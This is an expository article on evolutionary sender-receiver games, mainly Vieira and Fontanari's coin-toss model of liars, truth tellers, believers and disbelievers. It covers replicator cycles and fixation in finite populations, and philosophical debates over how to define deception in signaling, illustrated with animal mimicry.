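# Deception and discernment in evolutionary sender-receiver games with finite populations

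## What is an evolutionary sender-receiver game, and what counts as deception in it?

A sender-receiver game is a model of communication. One player, the sender, sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. The other player, the receiver, sees the signal but not the state, and then acts. Both players' payoffs depend on the state and the action. The philosopher David Lewis developed the framework in 1969 for players who want the same thing, such as two people trying to settle on a shared code. In his 2010 book *Signals*, Brian Skyrms also considered players whose interests conflict, in which case a sender may gain by misleading the receiver.

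The game becomes evolutionary when groups of senders and receivers play it repeatedly and the more successful ways of signaling and responding spread. Players don't need to reason about the other side. People may copy a neighbor who is doing well, and more successful animals may leave more young with the same habits. In both cases, the modeler asks which habits take over and for how long.

### The coin-toss game

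The smallest version with a conflict uses a coin toss. *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) models separate groups of N senders and N receivers. A sender tosses a coin, looks at it privately and reports heads or tails to a receiver. A liar always reports the wrong side and a truth teller always the right one. Neither report in itself lowers the sender's payoff. A believer acts on the report, while a disbeliever acts on its opposite.

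The sender wants the receiver to get the coin wrong, and earns b_s if that happens but loses c_s if the receiver gets it right. The receiver earns b_r for getting the coin right and loses c_r for getting it wrong. All four numbers are zero or positive. In each cell below, the sender's payoff comes first and the receiver's second.

| | Believer | Disbeliever |
|---|---|---|
| Liar | b_s, −c_r | −c_s, b_r |
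| Truth teller | −c_s, b_r | b_s, −c_r |

Every meeting has one winner and one loser. A role's stakes are the difference between its payoffs for winning and losing, which is b_s + c_s for senders and b_r + c_r for receivers. Only this difference matters for what follows, so a prize of 3 with a fine of 1 has the same effect as a prize of 2 with a fine of 2. The stakes can be quite different for the two roles, as when a fox risks missing a meal and the rabbit it hunts risks its life.

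In each of the four pairings of strategies in the table, one side can do better by switching. Suppose all senders lie and all receivers believe them. A receiver who switches to disbelief gets the coin right every time, so disbelief spreads. Once receivers disbelieve, a sender does better by telling the truth. Once senders tell the truth, a receiver does better by believing, and once receivers believe, a sender does better by lying, which completes the cycle. Game theorists call this structure matching pennies.

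If a share y of receivers believe, a liar earns b_s·y − c_s·(1 − y) on average and a truth teller earns b_s·(1 − y) − c_s·y, so the liar's advantage is (b_s + c_s)(2y − 1). Lying therefore does better than telling the truth when more than half the receivers believe, and worse when fewer do. Likewise, believing does better than disbelieving when fewer than half the senders lie. Nobody has a reason to change only when exactly half the senders lie and exactly half the receivers believe, and very large populations circle around that point without settling on it.

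In the lower right cell of the table, a sender who is out to deceive does so by telling the truth. Because a coin has only two sides, a receiver who acts on the opposite of a true report acts on a falsehood, which is what the sender wanted. Vieira and Fontanari (2024), in *A Soluble Model for the Conflict between Lying and Truth-Telling*, justify the cell by arguing that a sender who suspects that the receiver will not believe the report is more likely to succeed with the truth. The economist Matthias Sutter had already found the same behavior in the laboratory. In *Deception through telling the truth?!*, Sutter (2007) argued that a true message should count as deception if the sender chose it expecting the receiver not to follow it, and his subjects often did this. Truth tellers in the evolutionary game have no expectations, but truth-telling still spreads when disbelieving receivers are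 common.

Because the coin has only two sides, a receiver that knows a report is false also knows the truth. A receiver facing a habitual liar can therefore do as well as one facing a habitual truth teller, provided it acts on the opposite of what it is told.

### Six faces instead of two

The coin simplifies the die roll in Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy's 2012 behavioral experiments, where the sender reported the roll and the receiver then picked a number from one to six. In *Who never tells a lie?*, Vanberg describes the best-known treatment, which he repeated in Heidelberg. The experimenters told the sender that the die had come up 2. If the receiver also picked 2, both players got 20 dollars; otherwise, both got 30. The receiver did not know this, so a lie stood to help both players. Even so, 35 percent of the senders told the truth.

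Erat and Gneezy interpreted this as a pure reluctance to lie. Vanberg used a questionnaire to ask his own senders what they had expected, and 24 of the 32 who told the truth said they had expected the receiver to pick a different number. Of those 24, 19 said they had chosen their message to get the highest payoff. Senders were not rewarded for accurate answers, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it fits Sutter's finding that people can tell the truth to steer someone to a wrong guess.

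A receiver who knows that a die report of "five" is false still has five numbers to choose from and guesses right only one time in five, so disbelief helps much less than it does with a coin. Let p be the probability that the receiver follows the report. The receiver is right with probability p after a true report and (1 − p)/5 after a false one. These are equal at p = 1/6, which is the threshold Vanberg uses, compared with 1/2 in the coin-toss game. A sender who wants a wrong guess should therefore lie about the die whenever p exceeds 1/6.

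The die also changes the odds for receivers. If a share x of senders lie, a believer is right with probability 1 − x and a disbeliever with probability x/5, and these are equal when five in six senders lie. At that point, if lies are spread evenly over the false numbers, the report carries no information about the die, and receivers can do no better than guessing. The cycle of incentives to switch strategies remains, but chance now decides much of what happens after a disbelieved lie, and the sender still wins four times in five. Vieira and Fontanari chose a coin so that the receiver's success depends only on whether its trust or distrust matches what the sender does.

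### A butterfly as sender

Vieira and Fontanari take a standard biological example of such a conflict from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Monarch butterflies are poisonous. Viceroy butterflies are usually described as non-poisonous, but their wings look like a monarch's. This is Batesian mimicry, in which a harmless species imitates a dangerous or distasteful one. The butterflies are the senders, the blue jays that hunt them are the receivers, and the hidden state of the world is whether a given butterfly is fit to eat. A viceroy's wing pattern is in effect a false signal that it is poisonous, and a jay gets to eat the viceroy only if it disbelieves that signal.

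The butterfly example only partly matches the coin-toss game, and Vieira and Fontanari note that the payoffs need adjusting. A monarch's wing pattern correctly signals that it is poisonous, and both the monarch and the jay benefit when the jay heeds it. Jays that ignored the pattern would eat viceroys but also be poisoned by monarchs. The viceroy's interests conflict with the jay's, and how well its mimicry works depends on how many monarchs are around. In both the example and the game, deception requires no planning. Viceroys that looked like monarchs survived more often, and jays that responded well to the pattern ate better.

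### Copying, chance and fixation

An evolutionary model tracks strategy frequencies, here the share of senders who lie and the share of receivers who believe, as they change through individuals copying one another. In the rule that Vieira and Fontanari use, a randomly drawn sender and receiver play one round, then a second randomly drawn pair plays another. Each player in the first pair compares its payoff with that of the player in the same role in the second pair. If it did worse, it switches strategy with a probability equal to the payoff difference divided by the larger of the two roles' stakes. Otherwise it keeps its strategy. Rules in which one individual compares itself with one other are called pairwise comparison, and the random process they produce is called an imitation dynamics.

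If the stakes are 2 for senders and 4 for receivers, a losing sender who observes a winning sender copies it with probability 2/4, or one half, while a losing receiver who observes a winning receiver always copies it. Receivers therefore change strategy faster, and the speed ratio γ, the receivers' stakes divided by the senders', is 2. Players copy only others in their own role and don't see what the other role earns.

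This kind of copying often leads players to adopt the worse strategy. In a population of ten senders and ten receivers, lying is the worse strategy if seven of the receivers disbelieve what they are told. Suppose a liar and a truth teller each play one round, with different receivers. The truth teller wins and the liar loses with probability 7/15, and they do equally well with probability 7/15. With the remaining probability of 1/15, both meet believers and only the liar wins. A truth teller who compares payoffs may then switch to lying, even though lying is worse on average. Chance changes of this kind are called demographic noise. One such switch changes the share of liars by ten percentage points in a group of ten, but has a negligible effect in a group of a million. In the infinite populations of the standard theory, lucky and unlucky rounds cancel exactly, so only average payoffs matter.

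In a finite population, chance can eliminate a strategy. When the last truth teller becomes a liar, no sender is left to copy truth-telling from, so every sender lies from then on, and lying has reached fixation. Once both senders and receivers have fixed on a strategy, the population is in an absorbing state, which copying alone cannot change. If only the senders have fixed, the receivers can still change strategies.

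The coin-toss game has four absorbing states, one for each cell of the payoff table. Receivers win every round in two of them: truth tellers with believers, and liars with disbelievers. In the other two, liars with believers and truth tellers with disbelievers, receivers never get the truth and senders win every round. This is consistent with the earlier point that no pairing is safe. A lone disbeliever would do very well among liars and believers, and its strategy would probably spread, but one never appears without mutation, a random change that brings back a lost strategy.

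All of this assumes fixed roles, where a sender remains a sender for life, as a butterfly does. In Vieira and Fontanari's earlier model, a fair coin toss before every round decides who sends and who receives. Each player therefore needs a rule for each role, which gives four combined strategies, such as "lie when sending, believe when receiving". Individuals copy the whole combination, so when a player does well because it sees through lies, others copy its way of reporting along with its skepticism, whether or not that way of reporting helped. And since everyone spends half the time in each role, neither senders nor receivers can win as a group. Fixed roles suit predators and prey, or sellers and buyers who rarely change places, while randomly assigned roles seem closer to gossip among equals.

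### Deception without intention

On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief. Butterflies and the strategies in imitation dynamics have no such intentions. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, describe a broader view that many researchers on animal signals have adopted: a signal is deceptive if it misleads the receiver and the sender benefits from that. The benefit requirement replaces the intention requirement and rules out accidents, because the benefit explains why senders keep sending the signal.

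Skyrms developed the most influential formal version of this view. He defines a signal as misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. It is deceptive if senders use it systematically and gain at the receiver's expense. He illustrated this with a game of three equally likely states, with the sender's payoff again listed first.

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
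|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the sender uses one signal for states 1 and 2 and another for state 3. A receiver who gets the first signal considers states 1 and 2 equally likely. Act 3 gives the receiver a payoff of 8 in either state, while act 1 or act 2 would give 5 on average, so the receiver chooses act 3. The sender gets 10 instead of the 2 it would get under full disclosure, and the receiver gets 8 instead of 10. When the true state is 2, the signal also raises the probability of state 1 from a third to a half. This is deception by Skyrms's definition, and it is stable because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

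Skyrms used a variant of this game to argue against Immanuel Kant's view that truthfulness can be universal but lying cannot. As Sober (1994) explains in *The primacy of truth-telling and the evolution of lying*, Kant reasoned that if everyone made false promises, nobody would believe a promise. Skyrms answered that a population can settle into a state in which every signal deceives. Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, replied that the receivers in Skyrms's example only learn less than they might have and are not misled.

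Fallis and Lewis illustrate the point with a ball hidden under one of three cups. Someone who lifts the third cup and finds nothing now gives each of the other two a probability of one half. The probability of one wrong cup has gone up, yet this person has plainly learned something. The probabilities shift in the same way in Skyrms's game. The critics seem right that a definition is too wide if it can count ruling out a falsehood as misleading.

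Their repair has a drawback, which fireflies illustrate. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. When this imitation was new, males that saw the flash were too confident of finding a mate. Once the males' responses have adapted, the flash indicates the correct chances of a mate or a predator, and rules out only the possibility that neither is there. Fallis and Lewis accept that the flash is then no longer deceptive, even if it is still sneaky.

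The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* puts numbers on a similar case. Before any flash, the probabilities are one third for a mate, one sixth for a predator and one half for nothing. After the flash, an adapted receiver assigns two thirds to a mate and one third to a predator. When a predator is there, the flash has therefore raised the probability of the true state. A reader's comment on the essay gives a counterexample. Suppose 49 percent of people are good and honest, 49 percent are bad and honest, and 2 percent are bad and lie. Asked whether they are good, the first and last groups say yes. A listener who knows these figures will think a liar has a 49 in 51 chance of being good. The probability of "bad liar" has risen from 2 percent to about 4, but the listener wanted to know whether to trust this person, and the answer has badly misled them about that. Whether a signal misleads thus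 depends on how finely one divides the states, and the theory does not specify this.

Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a different test in 2011. He distinguished uses of a signal that help maintain a system of communication from uses that would undermine it if they became common, and he called the second kind deceptive. For example, a boy who cries wolf too often loses his audience. But Martínez's *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (2015) presents games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without destroying the flow of information. Fallis and Lewis dispute one of his examples but reach much the same conclusion with one of their own.

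Their case uses the payoffs in the table above. In state 1 the sender sends signal A seven times in nine and signal B otherwise. In state 2 the proportions are reversed, and state 3 has its own signal. After A, the receiver gives state 1 a probability of seven ninths. Act 1 would then bring 7.8 on average, just short of the sure 8 from act 3, so the receiver chooses act 3. Signal A is misleading in state 2 because it lowers the probability of the true state from a third to two ninths. This deception can survive overuse because the receiver's cautious option, act 3, yields 8 in both state 1 and state 2. Even if senders sent A every time in state 2, the receiver would have no reason to respond differently.

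In the later *Deception as cooperation*, Martínez treats sender and receiver as joint managers of a channel who have to agree on a code, and he looks for codes that divide the losses from their disagreement fairly. In Skyrms's game, one such code lies halfway between the arrangement that is best for the sender and the one that is best for the receiver. It can still contain a signal that moves the receiver away from the truth to the sender's benefit, which is misleading by Fallis and Lewis's standard as well as by Skyrms's. Martínez does not dispute the definition, but he objects to calling such an arrangement manipulative because of one signal when the code as a whole serves both parties. His objection has limited force for evolution because, as he concedes, none of the fair codes is an equilibrium, so at least one party could gain by departing from them.

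Much of this argument applies only when there are at least three states. With two, as Fallis and Lewis point out, a signal that makes the truth less likely must make the falsehood more likely, and all measures of accuracy agree. In the coin-toss game, if all senders lie and all receivers disbelieve them, "heads" reliably means tails, and the report carries as much information as an honest one would. If all senders tell the truth and all receivers disbelieve them, every report is true but every receiver is wrong. Neither population involves deception under a definition based only on how signals correspond to states. Vieira and Fontanari base payoffs on what the receiver ends up believing, so senders fail completely in the first population and succeed completely in the second. Discernment is likewise a receiver's success in reaching the truth, and disbelieving a liar counts as much as believing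 an honest sender.

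## What happens when the populations are infinite?

In an infinite population, luck averages out, so the shares of liars and believers follow fixed equations. The standard one is the replicator equation, under which a strategy grows in proportion to how far its average payoff exceeds the average for its role. In the coin-toss game, this equation produces endless cycles of lying, distrust, truth-telling and trust.

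### From payoffs to equations

Let x be the share of senders who lie and y the share of receivers who believe. If liars earn π_l on average and truth tellers earn π_t, the average sender earns x·π_l + (1 − x)·π_t, and a liar does better than that by (1 − x)(π_l − π_t). The difference π_l − π_t is the liar's advantage from the payoff table, (b_s + c_s)(2y − 1). The share of liars therefore changes at a rate proportional to (b_s + c_s)·x(1 − x)(2y − 1). The same steps for receivers give −(b_r + c_r)·y(1 − y)(2x − 1). Choosing a unit of time that absorbs the senders' stakes leaves only the speed ratio γ:

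dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −γ·y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

The share of liars grows when more than half the receivers believe, and the share of believers shrinks when more than half the senders lie. The factor x(1 − x) appears because players change strategy only by copying someone who uses a different one. If 60 percent of receivers believe, the share of liars grows at a rate of 0.05 when half the senders lie, but at only 0.002 when 99 percent do.

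The copying rule described earlier leads to the same equations. A truth teller can switch to lying only if it has just lost against a believer and then observes a liar who has just beaten another believer. In a very large population, this happens with probability x(1 − x)y². A liar can switch to truth-telling only if it and the truth teller it observes both met disbelievers, which happens with probability x(1 − x)(1 − y)². The difference between the two probabilities is x(1 − x)(2y − 1). Senders still frequently copy the worse strategy, but in an infinite population these mistakes only slow the change and never reverse it.

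Other copying rules can have a different limit. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, showed that pairwise comparison leads to the standard replicator equation as the population grows. The Moran process, in which individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoff relative to the population average, leads to an adjusted equation that divides each growth rate by that average. In matching pennies, this adjustment draws an infinite population toward an even mix, so the endless cycles depend on how players copy as well as on the conflict between them.

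### Five rest points

At a rest point, neither share changes. Four of the five rest points are the corners of the payoff table, where all senders use one strategy and all receivers use one strategy, so neither population has a second strategy to copy. To test whether a corner would survive a small disturbance, we add a few players who use a missing strategy and calculate whether they multiply.

| Population | Winning role | Strategy that can invade | Invader's initial growth rate |
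|---|---|---|---|
| Truth tellers, disbelievers | Senders | Believing | γ |
| Truth tellers, believers | Receivers | Lying | 1 |
| Liars, disbelievers | Receivers | Truth-telling | 1 |
| Liars, believers | Senders | Disbelieving | γ |

The strategy that can invade always belongs to the losing role. If γ is 2, a few disbelievers in a population of liars and believers at first grow in proportion to e^(2t), while a few truth tellers in the same population shrink in proportion to e^(−t). Such a point is a saddle, meaning that paths approach it from one direction and leave in another.

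The fifth rest point is the centre, where half the senders lie and half the receivers believe. Let u and v be small deviations of x and y from one half. The equations then reduce to du/dt = v/2 and dv/dt = −γu/2, which describe a weight on a spring without friction. Small oscillations neither grow nor die away, so the centre is neutral. Each cycle takes 4π/√γ units of time, or about 12.6 when the stakes are equal and 6.3 when the receivers' stakes are four times the senders'. With equal stakes, each player gets an average of one opportunity to copy per unit of time.

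Other games also lack a stable mix. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) explains that the replicator equation for two separate populations behaves, apart from changes in speed, like the flow of an incompressible fluid. Such a flow can move and stretch a patch of starting points, but it cannot squeeze the patch into a single point. So no mixture of all the strategies can attract nearby populations, whatever the payoffs.

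### Why the paths are closed loops

Vieira and Fontanari describe the paths with a quantity that stays constant as the shares change:

C = y(1 − y)·[x(1 − x)]^γ

C is constant because the time derivative of its logarithm is always zero. The change in y contributes γ(2x − 1)(2y − 1) to this derivative, and the change in x contributes the same amount with a minus sign.

One can picture C as the height of a hill above a square map, with the share of liars running from left to right and the share of believers from bottom to top. The hill peaks at the centre, where C equals 1/4^(1+γ), and falls to zero along all four edges. A population stays at the height where it started, so it moves along a contour line, which is a closed ring around the summit. The ring has no rest points, so the population goes all the way round and returns to its starting point.

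Suppose the stakes are equal, so γ = 1, and 60 percent of senders lie while 60 percent of receivers believe. Then C = 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.0576. The share of liars, x, reaches its extremes when the share of believers, y, is one half. At that point y(1 − y) = 0.25, so x(1 − x) = 0.0576 / 0.25 = 0.2304, which gives x = 0.36 or x = 0.64. The same calculation gives the same limits for believers.

From this start, lying spreads because most receivers believe, while belief declines because most senders lie. Liars peak at 64 percent just as belief falls to one half. Lying is then no longer advantageous, so it declines, but belief keeps falling until it reaches its low of 36 percent, when half of senders lie. Liars continue to fall to 36 percent, belief recovers to 64 percent, and the population returns to 60 percent liars and 60 percent believers. When γ differs from 1, the proportions in one role swing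 more widely than those in the other.

In the infinite model, neither role has an advantage in the long run. Receivers win a round with probability ½ − ½(2x − 1)(2y − 1), which varies between 48 and 52 percent on this loop. The logarithm of x(1 − x) changes at the rate −(2x − 1)(2y − 1). Because the logarithm returns to its starting value after each loop, the product (2x − 1)(2y − 1) must average zero, so receivers win exactly half the time over a full loop. This is true for every loop and every γ.

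Wider loops take longer because populations change slowly near the corners, where few players use a different strategy that others could copy. With equal stakes, a loop between 36 and 64 percent takes about 12.8 units of time, one between 10 and 90 percent about 16, and one between 1 and 99 percent about 24.

If all strategies are present at the start, none ever disappears. C starts above zero, and losing a strategy would require it to fall to zero, which cannot happen. Even a strategy used by one player in a million still has infinitely many players. In a finite population, strategies can disappear by chance, which eventually ends the cycles.

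### When each player takes both roles

In Vieira and Fontanari's 2024 model, players alternate between roles at random, and the four combined strategies are truth-telling believer, truth-telling disbeliever, lying believer and lying disbeliever.

When the stakes of the two roles are equal, the four strategies form a longer version of rock-paper-scissors. A truth-telling believer does well against a truth-telling disbeliever, because it gets the truth when receiving and misleads the other player when sending. It does badly in both roles against a lying believer. Against its own type, or against a lying disbeliever, it wins in one role and loses in the other. Working through the other pairs gives a circle:

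- Truth-telling believers beat truth-telling disbelievers.
- Truth-telling disbelievers beat lying disbelievers.
- Lying disbelievers beat lying believers.
- Lying believers beat truth-telling believers.

Two strategies that differ in both respects always draw, and their shares change by opposite percentages. When the share of truth-telling believers grows by one percent, the share of lying disbelievers shrinks by one percent, so the product of the two shares stays constant. The product for truth-telling disbelievers and lying believers is also constant. Like C when roles are fixed, these two constants keep the population on a closed loop.

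In one of Vieira and Fontanari's examples, the population starts with 10 percent truth-telling believers, 30 percent truth-telling disbelievers, 40 percent lying believers and 20 percent lying disbelievers. Multiplying the shares of truth-telling believers and lying disbelievers gives 0.02, and multiplying the other two shares gives 0.12. The share of truth-telling believers then swings between about 9 and 21 percent, and the share of truth-telling disbelievers between about 27 and 45 percent.

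The cycle breaks if one strategy is missing from the start. Without lying believers, no strategy beats the truth-telling believers. If the population starts with 10 percent truth-telling believers, 30 percent truth-telling disbelievers and 60 percent lying disbelievers, the truth-telling disbelievers die out, but first they reduce the share of lying disbelievers. The truth-telling believers end up with about 94 percent of the population and the lying disbelievers with the other 6 percent. These two strategies draw with each other, so their shares stay the same after that.

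When Vieira and Fontanari gave receivers twice the stakes of senders, the cycles died away and all four strategies survived. From the same 10-30-40-20 start, truth-telling believers and lying disbelievers each settled at about 14.5 percent, while truth-telling disbelievers and lying believers each settled at 35.5 percent. A start of 15, 25, 40 and 20 percent led to 17.7 and 32.3 percent instead. In both cases, half the players ended up lying and half believing, but the share of each strategy depended on the start. Vieira and Fontanari concluded that populations with unequal stakes converge to such rest points.

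That holds for only about half the possible kinds of starting point, as *The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games* (Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund, 1989) shows for games with two roles and two options in each. The paper uses a ratio, K, that stays constant throughout the process. Here, K is the product of the shares of truth-telling believers and lying disbelievers, divided by the product of the other two shares. When K equals 1, how a player reports is independent of how it receives, and the shares of liars and believers move in closed loops, as they do with fixed roles. When the stakes are unequal, paths spiral inward on one side of K = 1 and outward on the other.

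This happens because players copy whole combinations of strategies. Suppose K is below 1, so that liars tend to be believers. When more than half the players lie, believers do poorly. As believers decline, so do liars, which moves the share of liars back toward one half. When more than half the players believe, liars do well. As liars spread, so do believers, which moves the share of believers further from one half. The first effect is proportional to the receivers' stakes and the second to the senders', so the paths spiral inward if the receivers' stakes are higher. When K is above 1, both effects reverse.

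Vieira and Fontanari's two examples have K equal to about 0.17 and 0.3, with higher stakes for receivers, so the population moves inward in both. A population that started with 30 percent truth-telling believers, 10 percent truth-telling disbelievers, 20 percent lying believers and 40 percent lying disbelievers would have K equal to 6, and the same payoffs would send it outward. Gaunersdorfer and colleagues describe how such a population hovers near one uniform state, then switches abruptly to the next, staying longer each time, while two or three of the strategies become extremely rare.

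They doubted that real populations would continue to behave this way. On the outward side, a random fluctuation would eventually wipe out a rare strategy and leave the population fixed at an unpredictable corner. On the inward side, nothing holds a population at any one rest point, so fluctuations would make it drift along the line of rest points until it crossed to the outward side. Sexual reproduction can change this by reshuffling the genes for the two roles, which moves K toward 1 and brings the population closer to the closed loops of the fixed-role model.

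One of the examples, which Gardner and Morris had proposed, is a case of bluffing. A mantis shrimp that has just shed its shell would lose a fight over its cavity, but it may still lean out and raise its front limbs in threat. An intruder does not know whether the owner is weak. If weak owners flee, an owner that stays is probably strong, and intruders do best to withdraw. Weak owners then do better to bluff, so bluffing spreads until intruders do better to attack. Once intruders attack, weak owners do better to flee. If a weak owner gains more from keeping the cavity than it loses by bluffing, and intruders do better to attack when every weak owner bluffs, the frequencies follow closed loops from any mixed starting point that is not a rest point.

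### Is universal lying possible?

Vieira and Fontanari dispute Kant's claim that truthfulness can be universal but lying cannot. They make b_s + c_s negative, so that the sender gains when the receiver guesses the coin correctly. The model then has two stable uniform populations, one where everyone tells the truth and believes and another where everyone lies and disbelieves. A player who told the truth among lying disbelievers would mislead its listeners against its own interest, and a player who believed what it heard would guess wrong.

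Kant's premise that nobody would believe a universal liar is true of the second population. But his conclusion doesn't follow, because the receivers who disbelieve the liars still guess the coin correctly. Honesty and lying would not be symmetric if the game used a die instead of a coin.

I also doubt that these senders are lying in Kant's sense. They want the receiver to know the truth, and the receiver learns it. A community that always says "heads" for tails, and always understands it that way, seems to have swapped the meanings of two words. Kant's false promiser wants the listener to believe the promise, and the lie succeeds only if the listener does.

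The conflict version of the game is closer to that case, and it gives Kant partial support. If senders gain by misleading, a population of lying disbelievers is unstable because a truth-telling disbeliever would do better. But a population of truth-telling believers is also unstable, because a lying believer would do better. Universal lying is therefore no less stable than universal honesty, and Kant needed it to be. A Kantian could reply that instability isn't impossibility, since Kant asked whether a practice could exist as a universal law, while the model shows whether it would survive once someone tried something else.

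### Twenty thousand players

Vieira and Fontanari compared the four-strategy equations with simulations of 20,000 players. In these simulations, players compared their average payoffs against all opponents instead of the results of single rounds, so chance affected only which players were paired for comparison and whether a player switched strategies. With unequal stakes, four runs followed the equations very closely and settled near the predicted rest points.

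For equal stakes, Vieira and Fontanari chose a harsher test, in which lying disbelievers began with a share of 0.0005, or ten players. The equations predict a loop on which the share of truth-telling believers falls to about 0.00018, or fewer than four of the 20,000 players. All four runs followed the predicted curve until fewer than ten truth-telling believers remained, then diverged from one another. In one run, the lying disbelievers died out at time 27.3 and the truth-telling believers at time 42.6. Vieira and Fontanari expected every run to lose both strategies eventually. A larger population would delay the loss, but only an infinite one would prevent it.

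## Why does a finite population stop cycling, and how soon?

Nothing pulls a population back to a neutral loop after chance moves it off. If chance moves a population from a loop between 36 and 64 percent to one between 34 and 66 percent, the population follows the wider loop until chance moves it again. These changes add up until the population reaches an edge of the map, where one strategy has disappeared.

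### Why chance leads outward

With equal stakes, the height of the hill described earlier is x(1 − x)·y(1 − y), where x is the share of liars and y the share of believers. The lower a population is on the hill, the wider its loop. Suppose six of ten senders lie, so that x(1 − x) is 0.24. One more liar would lower this to 0.21, and one fewer would raise it to 0.25. If both changes are equally likely, the average afterwards is 0.23, a loss of 0.01. In a group of N senders, the average loss is 1/N² for any starting number of liars, as long as the group has both liars and honest senders.

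The same result follows from the geometry of the map. Because the rings around the summit are curved, a short straight step along a ring ends slightly outside it. Chance therefore scatters populations over different loops and, on average, moves them outward.

A chance run of copying can eliminate a strategy from any mixed state, so every finite population eventually becomes uniform and stops cycling. How soon this happens depends partly on how close the cycle comes to an edge of the state space, where a strategy is absent.

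*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models a related game between citizens who may commit a crime and inspectors who may check on them. A crime brings a gain g, minus a penalty p if an inspector catches the criminal. An inspection costs k and earns a reward r if it uncovers a crime. Inspections make crime unprofitable, a lack of crime makes inspections unprofitable, and a lack of inspections makes crime profitable again, so an infinite population follows closed loops here too.

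Suppose there are ten citizens per inspector, g and r are 4, k is 1, and at the start half the citizens are criminals and half the inspectors inspect. With a penalty of 40, the share of criminals swings between about 1.5 and 73 percent. With a penalty of 400, it falls to about five in ten trillion before recovering. A town of 1,000 citizens cannot follow that cycle, because its low point is far less than one criminal. When Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, crime almost always died out under very high penalties.

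### A wait proportional to the population

Vieira and Fontanari measured the fixation time in the coin-toss game by starting with half the senders lying and half the receivers believing, then running their copying rule until both roles were uniform. They measured time in units of N update steps, here called generations, which give each player about one opportunity to copy. For large populations, the mean fixation time grew in proportion to N. They checked this for speed ratios of 0.1, 1 and 4, with up to 800 players in each role.

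Fixation was fastest when the stakes were equal. When they are unequal, losing players in the lower-stakes role often fail to copy the winners they observe, which slows fixation.

Nicole, Sollich and Galla (2016), in *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas*, explain the proportionality with a random-walk argument. A random walker's typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. Here each step has length 1/N and there are about N steps per generation, so the typical distance after t generations is about √(t/N). The distance from the centre of the map to an edge does not depend on N, so reaching an edge takes on the order of N generations.

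In the model by Nicole and colleagues, each of two players has a population of N ideas, and each idea recommends one of two actions. The player draws one idea at random to play, and ideas that do well displace the others. The mathematics is the same as for two populations of individuals. When Nicole and colleagues simulated matching pennies with a pairwise comparison rule, the fixation time grew linearly with N, as the argument predicts.

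They also studied games without closed loops, where the waiting time grows quite differently.

| Behavior of an infinite population | Fixation time in a finite population | Effect of ten times as many players |
|---|---|---|
| One strategy takes over in each role | Proportional to log N | Adds a fixed amount |
| Closed loops | Proportional to N | Multiplies the time by ten |
| Stable mix of strategies | Exponential in N | Raises the time to about its tenth power |

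This agrees with the results of Antal and Scheuring's *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* for games with two strategies in a single population. Fixation is fast if, in an infinite population, at least one strategy can resist invasion when everyone uses it, and slow if only a mix of the two is stable. Fixation from closed loops takes an intermediate time, because selection neither pushes the population to an edge nor holds it in the middle.

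### Two limits in a different order

The linear waiting time seems to contradict the replicator equation, under which no strategy ever disappears. Vieira and Fontanari explain that the two results come from taking the same two limits in opposite orders.

For illustration, suppose the chance that all four strategies still exist after t generations is e^(−t/N) in a population of size N. After 1,000 generations, this is 37 percent for a population of 1,000 and 99 percent for a population of 100,000. As N grows with t fixed at 1,000, the chance approaches 100 percent, and the population follows the replicator equation. But in a population of 100,000, the chance falls to 37 percent after 100,000 generations and to less than one in 20,000 after a million. For any finite N, it approaches zero as t grows.

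In simulations with 1,000 players in each role, four runs stayed close to the replicator curves for about one cycle. Over longer times the runs drifted away from their cycles, and each ended with a single strategy in each role. Which pair of strategies remains depends on the speed ratio.

Vieira and Fontanari consider the second order more relevant because real populations are finite and the long-term outcome matters most. But finite size alone does not settle which order is relevant. In a population of ten million, the payoffs may change long before ten million generations have passed. The replicator equation is a good guide for times much shorter than N generations, and the fixation results for times much longer.

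### The drift under pairwise comparison

How fast a population moves outward depends on how players copy. *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts* (Claussen, 2007) calculates this speed for Richard Dawkins's Battle of the Sexes, in which males may be faithful or not and females may or may not insist on a long courtship. With payoffs of 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, this game is equivalent to the coin-toss game with equal stakes. This section restates the calculation in terms of liars and believers.

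Distance from the centre is measured by H = −x(1 − x)y(1 − y), the height of the hill with a minus sign. H is −1/16 at the centre and 0 at the edges, so it rises when the population moves outward. If one truth teller becomes a liar, H changes by y(1 − y)·[(2x − 1)/N + 1/N²]. If one liar becomes a truth teller, the first term in the brackets changes sign and the second stays the same. Let T⁺ and T⁻ be the probabilities of these two events in one update step. The senders' expected contribution to the change in H is then

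y(1 − y)·[(2x − 1)(T⁺ − T⁻)/N + (T⁺ + T⁻)/N²].

The first term comes from selection and is zero if both events are equally likely. The second comes from the random steps and is always positive. Receivers contribute the same expression with x and y exchanged and with their own probabilities.

Players change strategies by a copying rule called the local update, a version of pairwise comparison. A player compares its average payoff with that of another player in the same role and adopts the other's strategy with probability ½ + (w/2) × (the other's payoff advantage), where w is the selection strength. At w = 0, payoffs don't matter and players copy at random.

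A liar's average payoff exceeds a truth teller's by 2(2y − 1), so T⁺ − T⁻ equals 2w·x(1 − x)(2y − 1), while T⁺ + T⁻ is simply x(1 − x). Selection among senders therefore contributes

2w·x(1 − x)y(1 − y)(2x − 1)(2y − 1)/N,

and selection among receivers contributes the same amount with a minus sign. The two cancel in every state of the population. Only the random steps remain, and they raise H by 2x(1 − x)y(1 − y)/N² on average. Over all possible states, x(1 − x) has a mean of 1/6, and so does y(1 − y), which makes the average drift 2 × 1/36 × 1/N², or 1/(18N²).

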